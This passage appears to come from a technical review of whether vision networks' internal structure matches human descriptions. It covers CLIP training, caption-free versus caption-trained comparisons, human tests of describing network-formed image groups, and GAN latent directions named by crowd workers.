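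They tested this method, language-shaped learning, on two tasks. In ShapeWorld, the network receives four artificial pictures that all show the same spatial relation between two shapes, and predicts whether another picture shows it too. In the bird task, it receives one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and assigns new photographs to those species. Paid workers had described the training birds without naming the species, and the main experiment used 20 descriptions per species. The weight $\lambda$ was 20 for ShapeWorld and 5 for the birds.

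| Task | Accuracy without captions | Accuracy with captions |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld, pretrained image features | 60.6% | 67.3% |
| ShapeWorld, four-layer network trained from scratch | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Birds | 58.0% | 61.2% |

Without captions, the four-layer network had learned almost nothing about ShapeWorld, as its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. ShapeWorld accuracy fell when Mu and colleagues gave each task another task's captions, so the content of the descriptions mattered there. They suspect that lists of attributes would help about as much as sentences do.

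A more recent variant needs no decoder. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, pass one description per class through a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each batch of $N$ pictures, they calculate a table $S_v$ of the similarities between all pairs of image vectors, and a table $S_l$ of the similarities between the matching description vectors. The caption loss is replaced by

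$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2 .$$

Accuracy rose from 58.7 to 65.6 per cent on TinyImageNet, and from 71.5 to 80.6 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For these networks, a later test comparing the two sets of similarities would largely measure what they were trained to do.

### Matching pictures with captions

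CLIP, the best-known network trained on captions, learns to pick the right caption for a picture out of a large batch. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany a picture.

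Each training step takes $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Two learned matrices project these vectors into a common space, where the program scales them all to length 1. Call the results $u_i$ for picture $i$ and $v_j$ for caption $j$. Their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, and dividing it by a learned number $\tau$, the temperature, gives a score for every possible pairing:

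$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\tau}.$$

The correct pairings lie on the diagonal of this $N \times N$ table. Reading along a row, the loss converts one picture's scores into probabilities over all the captions and penalises a low probability for the right one. Reading down a column, it does the same for one caption over all the pictures. The total is the average of both:

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

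For example, a picture in a batch of two might have a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. Dividing by the starting temperature of 0.07 gives scores of 4.29 and 2.86. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.81, so the loss is $-\log 0.81 \approx 0.21$. If training moves the cosines to 0.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.997 and the loss falls almost to zero. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each picture was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

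Training therefore directly increases the match between a picture's vector and its caption's vector, and a high match on new pictures shows that this effect generalises.

However, the loss does not determine what each coordinate of the common space measures. If we rotate all the image and text vectors by the same matrix $Q$, each coordinate measures something different, but the loss stays the same because every inner product is unchanged, $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u\cdot v$. The loss therefore does not require any single coordinate to match a word, let alone a neuron in an earlier layer. A CLIP neuron that responds only to pets would be more surprising than a CLIP vector that lies close to the vector for the caption "a pet".

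### How much a match should change our minds

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the images, the task and the architecture would produce some structure without any descriptions, and let $M$ be a match between the network and descriptions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid M)}{P(\text{not } H \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid H)}{P(M \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

A match supports $H$ only if it is more probable when $H$ is true than when $H$ is false. The following example uses made-up numbers and starts from even odds.

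| Network | $P(M \mid H)$ | $P(M \mid \text{not } H)$ | Ratio | $P(H)$ after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure to language | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| Some indirect exposure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| Trained on descriptions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the network does not have the structure if $H$ is false, so a match can arise only from an artefact of the people, the data or the score. Good controls reduce the 0.10 probability of such a match. In the last row, training on the descriptions would have produced the structure whether or not $H$ is true, so the match is almost no evidence for $H$, and citing it as evidence would be circular.

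The same match can also be used to test whether the caption training worked. Suppose a match has a probability of 0.95 if the training worked and 0.20 if it didn't. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that it worked, a match raises that to 83 per cent, and the absence of a match lowers it to 6 per cent.

Researchers can use supervision to change what a network learns, for example so that it can recognise birds from fewer photographs, and a probe to measure what it has learned. To isolate the effect of captions, they can train two networks that differ only in whether they receive captions, then apply the same probe to both. The difference between the probe results is the effect of the captions, and any match to human descriptions in the caption-free network needs another explanation.

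### The same pictures with and without captions

CLIP's published versions learned from far more pictures than most image-only networks, so a direct comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data. Several groups have therefore trained both kinds of network on the same pictures. The image-only networks use self-supervised training, in which the targets come from the pictures themselves. For example, the network learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one photograph.

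*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on images alone with networks also trained on captions, using about 120,000 photographs that each had five captions written by paid workers. The researchers then froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their activations for 12 other tasks. Average accuracy was 56.0 per cent with images alone, 57.5 per cent with captions, and 61.3 per cent when training drew on all five captions. With 100,000 pictures from the web, captions made the results worse. Web captions often give background instead of describing the picture, so "language supervision" from captions can be much weaker than the term suggests.

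Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same 10 million pictures, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. In the same kind of test, CLIP and DINO scored almost equally on ImageNet (65.8 and 66.4 per cent), but CLIP was much better at telling apart models of car (74.7 against 54.1 per cent) and species of bird (52.3 against 43.0). Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that were similar in one network's representations but not in the other's. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a kind of object or some written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style.

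Larger networks and more data can close much of the gap. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network on the same 2 billion web pictures. They connected each network to the same language model, trained the language model to use the network's output, and averaged the results over 16 sets of questions about pictures.

| Size of vision network (parameters) | Images only | Images and captions |
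|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

The image-only networks improve with every increase in size and overtake CLIP at 5 billion parameters. So a network can represent the information needed to answer these questions without being trained on captions. The test doesn't show that the information was already in a language-like form, though, because the language model was trained extensively to read it.

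In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) measured something closer to a match with descriptions. They started from attributes that people had listed for everyday objects, such as "is dangerous" or "has 4 legs". People leave out the obvious (they had listed teeth for the tiger but not for the cat), so a language model labelled which of 278 attributes apply to each of 1,854 objects. Oneata and colleagues then trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the networks' activations. They scored each classifier on precision and recall combined, then subtracted the score a classifier would get using only how common the attribute is.

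| Network | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | none | 15.4 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million pictures with category names | 29.0 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million pictures | 35.6 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million pictures | 44.5 |
| CLIP | 400 million pictures with captions | 48.4 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion pictures with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma | text only | 49.8 |

DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scores 29 points above the untrained network. SigLIP, which was trained with captions, scores 35 points above it. Most of the match therefore doesn't require captions. We can't attribute the 6-point difference to captions, because SigLIP was also trained on many more pictures. The scores may also exaggerate how specific the match is. Most things that taste good are foods, so a classifier that detects food will do well on "tastes good" without representing taste.

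### Words that reach a network indirectly

Networks trained without captions may still have learned from human language, most obviously through category names. A label such as "goldfish" is a one-word description that someone chose. Training on category names doesn't guarantee a close match with other descriptions. In Oneata and colleagues' results, Max ViT, which was trained with category names, scored lower than ViT-MAE, which was trained on the same collection of pictures without them, although the two also differ in architecture.

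Networks also do not need many categories to agree with human judgements of which objects are similar. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, kept the pictures and architecture fixed and varied only the number of classes. To create the classes, they took the vectors that an existing network gave to all the pictures, found the direction along which these varied most, and split the pictures at the median. Splits along two further directions produced eight classes. Networks trained on these eight classes agreed better with the human judgements than a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

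A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, but that information may come from human words. The existing networks in the main experiments were CLIP, which learned from captions, and AlexNet, which learned from category names. When Mehta and Bonner split the pictures by raw pixel values instead, the new networks resembled brain activity less than an untrained network did. Splits based on DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone, gave results similar to those from CLIP and AlexNet. The DINOv3 result is evidence against human words as the source, but it doesn't rule them out, because the pictures DINOv3 learned from include many written words.

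The training images contain words on signs, packaging and screenshots. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names on 96 background photographs. For each background, they took the network's vector for the picture with the word on it and subtracted its vector for the same picture with the lettering scrambled. They then averaged the differences to get one direction per word. A country's capital was among the ten words closest to the country's name, out of 1,560 candidates, for 60 per cent of countries in a large version of DINOv3, 55 per cent in a version of CLIP and almost none in the older DINOv2. The direction for a printed word such as "tiger" also tended to point towards the network's average vector for photographs of the thing the word names.

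"Germany" and "Berlin" don't look alike, so DINOv3 must have learned this association from its training pictures, which came mainly from public Instagram posts. Gjølbye and colleagues leave open whether it came from the scenes around the words or from words that appear together in one picture. A web-trained network with 1 billion parameters from Fan and colleagues' project found none of the capitals, so text in web pictures is not enough by itself.

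Text in pictures can still have a large effect. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter image-only network on the 1.3 per cent of their pictures that contained charts, tables or documents. Its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4. A CLIP network trained on the whole collection with captions scored 36.1.

Language can also determine which pictures a network is trained on. To build CLIP's dataset, Radford and colleagues searched for pictures whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and phrases from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 picture-text pairs per query. Even without their captions, the pictures in such a collection over-represent things people name. An image-only network trained on them therefore belongs in the middle row of the table of made-up probabilities rather than the first.

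We can also look for structure that language supervision did not directly teach. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on one child's head-camera video paired with the parents' speech. They found units that matched words the parents never used in the training data, such as "rug". The parents' speech could not have taught the network that word, but it may have indirectly helped the network learn to recognize rugs, for instance if they talked about toys lying on one.

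As a control, Ke and colleagues also applied their labelling method to a copy of the network with random weights. It found a matching unit for about 28 per cent of 200 kinds of object, compared with just under half in the trained network. If we treat these figures as rough probabilities, a match for any one object is less than twice as likely with learning as without it, so it is limited evidence of learning. Ke and colleagues therefore also tested whether a unit could pick out the named object from four pictures.

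Language models are different because they are trained entirely on people's words. People write about dangerous objects, so it is unsurprising that Gemma's activations predict which objects are dangerous. But ordinary text does not describe the model's activations or assign the concept of danger to a particular neuron. (A verbalizer, in contrast, learns from text paired with activations.) If a description fits one neuron in a language model, we can expect the concept to be somewhere in the network, but we need separate evidence that it is concentrated in that neuron.

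## Image groups found without labels, described by one person and recognised by another

The image networks SeLa and MoCo learn from pictures alone, so captions and category names cannot directly account for what they represent. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) used each network to sort ImageNet pictures into groups. They collected a written description of each group they tested, then measured whether other people could use it to recognise new members.

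### How the two networks group pictures

SeLa learns from labels that it assigns itself. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, train it by alternating two steps. They fix the labels and train the network to predict them, then fix the network and reassign the labels to fit its predictions. Both steps reduce the usual classification loss. Giving every picture the same label would bring this loss to zero without the network learning anything, so Asano and colleagues require all the groups to be the same size.

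He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, train MoCo without labels, using pairs of random crops taken from the same photograph and altered in colour. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second crop in place of the caption. Because MoCo produces only vectors, Laina and colleagues grouped them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

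They used 3,000 groups for each network. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, so a SeLa group holds about 427 pictures and an average category about 1,280. Even if SeLa separated the categories perfectly, it would have to split a typical one into three groups.

As with CLIP's pictures, people still influenced the groups by choosing the pictures. ImageNet's creators collected them by category, and most show an object clearly.

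### Recognising a group from examples or from words

In the learnability test, a person sees ten pictures from a group and two new pictures, and has to choose which of the new ones belongs to the group. Let $\mathcal X_c$ be the group, $\hat{\mathcal X}_c$ the ten examples, $x_0$ the new member and $x_1$ an outsider. A random bit $z$ sets the order. The pair appears as $(x_z, x_{1-z})$, so the member comes first if $z = 0$ and second if $z = 1$. The person $h$ answers 0 or 1, and the learnability of the group is

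$$C(\mathcal X_c) = \mathbb E\big[\, z = h(\hat{\mathcal X}_c, x_z, x_{1-z}) \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The describability test uses the same pairs of new pictures but replaces the ten examples with a description $D_c$:

$$C(\mathcal X_c, D_c) = \mathbb E\big[\, z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z}) \,\big].$$

For example, SeLa formed a group of baby pictures. ImageNet has no such category, and the most common label in the group is "bassinet". Suppose the outsider is a picture of a train and $z = 1$. The train then appears first and the new baby picture second, so the correct answer is 1. Another person sees the same two pictures below the word "babies". If 57 of 60 such answers are correct, the group's describability is 0.95.

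Guessing gives a score of 0.5. If people recognise the member in a fraction $k$ of tasks and guess in the rest, the score is $C = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2C - 1$. In this simple model, a score of 0.95 means that people recognise the member in 90 per cent of tasks, and a score of 0.72 means that they recognise it in 44 per cent.

Laina and colleagues created 20 tasks for each group and gave each task to three people. On Mechanical Turk, 25,829 participants answered about 12,000 different tasks. In the describability test, nobody could answer more than one task per group per day, which made it harder to learn the group from the tasks.

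### Groups that match no category

To compare the groups with ImageNet's categories, Laina and colleagues calculated each group's purity:

$$\Pi(\mathcal X_c) = 1 - \frac{H(l(\mathcal X_c))}{\log K}.$$

Here $l$ gives the ImageNet label of each picture, $K = 1{,}000$ is the number of labels, and $H$ is the entropy, which grows as the labels become more varied. Purity is 1 for a group with a single label, $1 - \log 2/\log 1000 \approx 0.90$ for a group split evenly between two labels, and 0.33 for one spread evenly over 100 labels.

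They tested ten groups from each network in each band of purity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the outsider came from another group chosen at random, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Purity | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 (68.0–75.4) | 84.2 (81.0–87.0) | 89.8 (87.1–92.1) | 78.3 (74.8–81.6) |
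| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 (92.0–95.9) | 95.3 (93.3–96.9) | 93.8 (91.6–95.6) | 95.0 (92.9–96.6) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 (95.5–98.3) | 94.3 (92.2–96.0) | 96.5 (94.7–97.8) | 96.5 (94.7–97.8) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 (98.8–100) | 97.0 (95.3–98.2) | 98.8 (97.6–99.5) | 96.3 (94.5–97.7) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 (96.5–99.0) | 95.8 (93.9–97.3) | 100 (99.4–100) | 98.0 (96.5–99.0) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 (99.1–100) | 99.0 (97.8–99.6) | 99.5 (98.5–99.9) | 97.8 (96.3–98.8) |
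| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 (97.6–99.5) | 98.8 (97.6–99.5) | 99.2 (98.1–99.7) | 98.5 (97.2–99.3) |

People recognise groups of middling purity almost as well as pure ones. A group spread evenly over 32 labels has a purity of about 0.5, yet people recognise such groups about 95 per cent of the time. On 20 real ImageNet categories, they scored 99.0 per cent when they saw examples and 95.6 per cent when they read the category's name. They may have scored lower with names because some are misleading, such as "admiral" and "monarch", which are butterflies in ImageNet.

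Laina and colleagues also measured how much the three people's answers agreed, using Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. In SeLa's lowest band, $\alpha$ was 0.33 with examples and 0.64 with descriptions. In every higher band, it was at least 0.86 for both networks and both tests.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about a whole band. They treat the 600 answers in each cell as independent, but those answers cover only ten groups and 200 pairs of pictures. A different sample of ten groups could considerably change the result for the lowest band.

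### When a description works better than examples

In SeLa's lowest band, people did 12 points better with a description than with ten examples. Many of the groups in this band consist of blurry or grainy pictures. Someone who sees a blurry dog, a blurry car and a blurry cup will probably look for a shared type of object and find none, but if they read the description "low quality photo", they know to look at sharpness.

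The opposite happened in MoCo's lowest band, where people scored 89.8 per cent from examples and 78.3 per cent from descriptions. A description can fail because the group has no common property or because the writer missed it, and the score from examples helps to tell which. People could learn these groups from pictures, so the descriptions must have left something out. Captions written by a program did better than the human descriptions in this band, at 83.7 per cent.

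The program first captions each picture separately. It then selects the caption that is most similar in meaning to the others in its group and least similar to captions from other groups. This works less well when the common property is a material or a shape. A group that a person might call "felt material" received a caption about a tennis ball, and a group of black circles received one about a cup of coffee. Even so, people using the program's captions scored between 93 and 98 per cent in every SeLa band except the lowest. The easy outsiders may partly explain why such a crude method scored so high.

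### Telling a group from its nearest neighbour

An image chosen at random from outside the group usually has little in common with it, so a vague description may be enough to rule that image out. Two reviewers raised this problem in the published reviews from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper. One pointed out that a caption could mention the wrong food and still lead people to the right picture if the other picture showed a car. The other objected that random outside images make the task easy, and Laina and colleagues responded with a harder version of the learnability test.

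In this version, the outsider is a hard negative, a picture from the group most similar to the target. If $\alpha(\mathcal X)$ is the average vector of the pictures in a group, the outsider comes from the group

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \neq c} \big\lVert \alpha(\mathcal X_c) - \alpha(\mathcal X_{c'}) \big\rVert .$$

Scores fell to between 55.3 and 72.2 per cent for SeLa and between 56.8 and 74.8 per cent for MoCo. For SeLa groups with purity between 0.8 and 0.9, the score fell from 99.8 to 63.8 per cent. Agreement between people also fell, to between 0.07 and 0.52.

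The groups may still be coherent. There are three times as many groups as categories, so a group's nearest neighbour often shows the same thing. Two groups of snow leopards, for example, differ mainly in whether the pictures are portraits or full-body views. Ten examples may not reveal which difference matters, and some groups may not differ in any way that a person could learn.

Laina and colleagues used hard negatives only with examples, so the drop does not directly measure the quality of the descriptions. But the same problem must affect descriptions, because the 3,000 SeLa groups received only 2,136 different captions, and 21 groups share "dogs playing in the grass". That caption fits images from any two of these groups equally well, so a reader asked to choose between them can only guess. A random outsider comes from one of the other 20 groups only about $20/2999 \approx 0.7$ per cent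 of the time. The caption could therefore score as high as 99.7 per cent with random outsiders, but only 50 per cent with outsiders from a group that shares it.

Another of their experiments measures the effect more directly by replacing the human reader with the network. They searched the web for pictures using each caption and had SeLa assign the results to groups. In 91 per cent of comparisons, SeLa gave a picture found with a group's own caption a higher probability of belonging to that group than a picture found with the caption of another group chosen at random. It assigned only 8 per cent of the pictures to the right group out of 3,000, however, which is far above chance but far too low for the caption to identify the group. For the groups in the human tests, the figure was 13 per cent for pictures found with the program's captions and 18 per cent for those found with human descriptions.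 The search engine may have caused some of the errors.

Descriptions of features in language models have the same weakness. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled in two language models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. About 82 per cent of the features shared their label with another feature, and 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns". McCann proved that the usual detection scores, which measure how well a description predicts when its feature is active, do not change when other features have the same description.

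### What the groups leave open

Earlier studies often asked people to name a set of pictures or to judge whether it showed a single concept. Such answers are hard to check, since a person can confidently name something unrelated to how the network formed the set. Laina and colleagues instead measure whether someone else can use the name to choose correctly. Each task then has a right answer, although careless raters can still pull the scores towards 50 per cent.

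However, their tests of groups made from a representation show little about how the network uses those groups. K-means would have divided MoCo's vectors into 3,000 groups even if they formed a continuous cloud, and MoCo itself never uses these groups. SeLa does train on its groups, but the experiments do not change its activations to find out what depends on them. Repeating the tests with groups made from an untrained network or from raw colours would be a useful control. People could probably recognise "mostly blue pictures" well, and a high score for such groups would show how much of the result needs no learning.

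Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, replaced the human raters with a simple predictor so that they could compare many networks. The predictor receives a list of concepts in each picture, such as objects, materials and textures, and has to predict the picture's group $g$. If $y$ is the list of concepts, the score estimates the mutual information

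$$I(g, y) = H(g) - H(g \mid y),$$

which is the reduction in uncertainty about the group once the concepts are known. Unlike a choice against a random outsider, this score penalises failure to separate neighbours. If two equally large groups always have the same concepts, the predictor can do no better than give each a probability of one half, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The method can also detect a group of red apples in a network that does not separately represent "red". But it can only find concepts that are on the list, whereas a person can write down something nobody expected.

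### Predicting where a feature will activate

Researchers have also used two-way choices to test single units and features. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two new pictures would strongly activate a feature. People were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic images made to activate the feature, and did even better with natural pictures. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this kind of test to compare networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret.

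In these tests people also see pictures that activate the feature very little, so they can succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which should contain almost no information about the feature. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. In the earlier study, people had scored 83 and 80 per cent on these networks. Subtracting these baselines leaves 23 and 26 points, which reverses the order of the two networks.

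Colin and colleagues avoid this shortcut by asking people to click on the place in a new picture where a feature will activate. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six networks. For each feature, people see a synthetic image that strongly activates it, several natural pictures that do so too, and heat maps showing where it activates in them. A heat map of the new picture, hidden from the participant, determines the score. If $p$ is the fraction of pixels with a value no higher than at the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ is the same fraction for the map's mean value, then

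$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p / p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean activation is at the 60th percentile of the pixels. A click at the 90th percentile scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.875$, and a click at the 30th scores 0.25. A click on a point of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Someone who ignored the hints and always clicked on the main object might well score above 0.5, so it would be useful to know that score.

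The experiment included 228 participants and 1,677 trials per network. ViT-B, which was trained on category names, had the highest median score, 86 per cent. DINOv3, CLIP and a smaller network of the same kind as ViT-B all scored about 80 per cent, and DINOv2 and SigLIP about 71. Training on captions did not make features easier to locate than training on category names. The comparison may favour the networks trained on category names, though, because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet pictures.

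Scores were higher for networks whose similarities between broad kinds of object resembled human judgements ($r = 0.84$, $p = 0.04$). They were not significantly related to agreement on finer judgements, such as which of two similar pictures is closer to a third. With only six networks, this is weak evidence about the cause. But in another experiment, reported in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), further training on those finer judgements raised DINOv2's score from 71.2 to 86.8 per cent. After this training, its features also covered smaller areas of the picture, which may have made them easier to find, since concentrated activation was the best predictor of the click score in the six-network comparison. The extra training also reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 84 to 77 per cent.

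Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues also asked people to describe features in words and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the feature's pictures, and they measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68, but DINOv2 came last for agreement between descriptions and second to last for their fit to the pictures.

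## Image-generator directions named by people

Laina and colleagues could measure how well a description fitted a group of pictures, but not whether the network used the property described. An image generator allows a more direct test because its output is a picture. If people describe a change inside the generator as "snow", researchers can make the same change when generating a new picture and ask other people whether snow appears. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues collected 5,120 descriptions of such changes, calculated a direction for each word, and tested the words by editing pictures.

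### How a latent vector becomes a picture

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) studies the generator of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into a picture. It is trained together with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. Nobody decides in advance what each number in $z$ controls.

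Schwettmann and colleagues used BigGAN, trained on photographs of 365 types of scene. This generator also receives a vector $y$ that specifies the scene type, so the same $z$ can produce a kitchen or a lake:

$$x = G(z; y).$$

People's words therefore entered the training as category names, but not as captions. To edit a picture, we add a direction $d$ of length 1, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$, and run the generator again:

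$$x^* = G(z + \alpha d; y).$$

Moving along a direction is an intervention, so if the picture changes, the generator responds to that direction. It must still be shown that a word describes the change.

### Choosing directions to describe

A step in a random direction usually changes several things at once, as Voynov and Babenko show with pictures of handwritten digits. Schwettmann and colleagues wanted simpler changes, but without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. Their solution was to choose directions that change one layer of the generator as little as possible. If $G_\ell$ is the first $\ell$ layers, they start from a random $d$ and adjust it step by step to reduce

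$$\big\lVert G_\ell(z + d, y) - G_\ell(z, y) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert d \rVert = 1.$$

Suppose a layer's output were $(3z_1,\, 0.1z_2)$. A step of length 1 along the latent number $z_1$ would change the output by 3, and the same step along $z_2$ would change it by 0.1, so the procedure would turn $d$ towards $z_2$.

Later layers control finer details of the picture, so directions chosen for different layers should produce different kinds of change. Schwettmann and colleagues began with the last layer and worked backwards, keeping each new direction at right angles to those already chosen for later layers. They then added some directions at right angles to all the others, to capture changes that the procedure had excluded. They call the results layer-selective directions. The formula does not take human perception into account, so a direction could satisfy it without having any visible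 effect.

The researchers chose 20 directions for each of 64 latent vectors, or 1,280 in total, and showed each direction in four scene types: cottage, kitchen, lake and medina (an outdoor market). This made 5,120 pairs of pictures, all using a step size of 6. For each pair, a Mechanical Turk worker wrote one or two sentences about how the scene changed from the first picture to the second. One worker wrote of a cottage, "Snow is added and the sky is electric blue with eerie dark clouds".

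A program then corrected the spelling, reduced words to their basic forms, and removed general words such as "scene". It assigned phrases such as "less green" to the opposite direction. The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts. Of these, 1,372 occurred more than once, and 609 of those occurred in only one scene type. Among the concepts that occurred more than 20 times, 48 per cent were attributes such as "warmer", 32 per cent were objects such as "cabinet", and 20 per cent concerned geometry, such as "angle".

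### Splitting sentences into one direction per word

Most descriptions mention several changes, so a direction described as "snow, sky, blue, dark" isn't yet a direction for "snow". Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the directions for single words add up:

$$d(\text{tall red building}) \approx d(\text{tall}) + d(\text{red}) + d(\text{building}).$$

Let $W$ have one row per description and one column per word, with a 1 wherever the description contains the word. The matrix $D$ has the described directions as its rows, in the same order. The unknown matrix $E$ has one row per word, so each row of $WE$ is the sum of the directions for the words in one description. Ridge regression chooses the $E$ that minimises

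$$\lVert WE - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $E$ to zero gives

$$2W^\top(WE - D) + 2\lambda E = 0,$$

$$(W^\top W + \lambda I)\,E = W^\top D,$$

$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D.$$

The first term is ordinary least squares, which Andreas and Klein used to fit their matrix for "not". The second term penalises long vectors. The 1,280 descriptions of cottages contain 1,166 distinct words, so without this penalty the regression could reproduce almost every direction, including the quirks of individual descriptions. It would also have no unique solution for two words that always occurred together.

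As a small made-up example, suppose one person describes the direction $(1, 0)$ as "snow", and another describes $(0.6, 0.8)$ as "snow, dark". Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | "snow" | "dark" | "dark", rescaled to length 1 |
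|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.16) | (0.04, 0.32) | (0.12, 0.99) |
| 100 | (0.016, 0.008) | (0.006, 0.008) | (0.59, 0.80) |

With no penalty, the regression subtracts the snow direction from the second description and assigns the rest to "dark". With $\lambda = 100$, "dark" points almost exactly along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction for "snow, dark", so the regression has hardly separated the two words.

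Schwettmann and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$. This penalty is added to the diagonal of $W^\top W$, where each word's entry is the number of times it occurs. Only about 150 words occur more than 20 times in all the descriptions, so for most words the penalty is much larger than the count. For these words, the regression must be doing little more than averaging the directions that people described with each word. Averaging can still isolate a concept, because if "snow" occurs with "dark" in one description and with "tree" in another, the other changes partly cancel out.

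### Testing the words on new pictures

For the main test, new workers saw a starting picture, a word, and four edited versions of the picture. One version used the word's direction, and the others used directions for other words. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The test used three new starting pictures for each word and collected five answers for each picture.

Another test applied directions from one type of scene to a different type, such as applying the "tree" direction from cottage scenes to a lake scene. The last test combined pairs of words by averaging their directions.

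| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting picture | 60% | 76% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Different scene type | 37% | 39% | 43% | 37% | 39% |
| Pair of words | 40% | 44% | 51% | 41% | 44% |

If people either recognise the right picture or guess among all four, a score of 66 per cent means they recognised it about 55 per cent of the time. The method gave similar results on a version of BigGAN trained on ImageNet, with 61.6 per cent correct for lakes and 61.1 per cent for barns.

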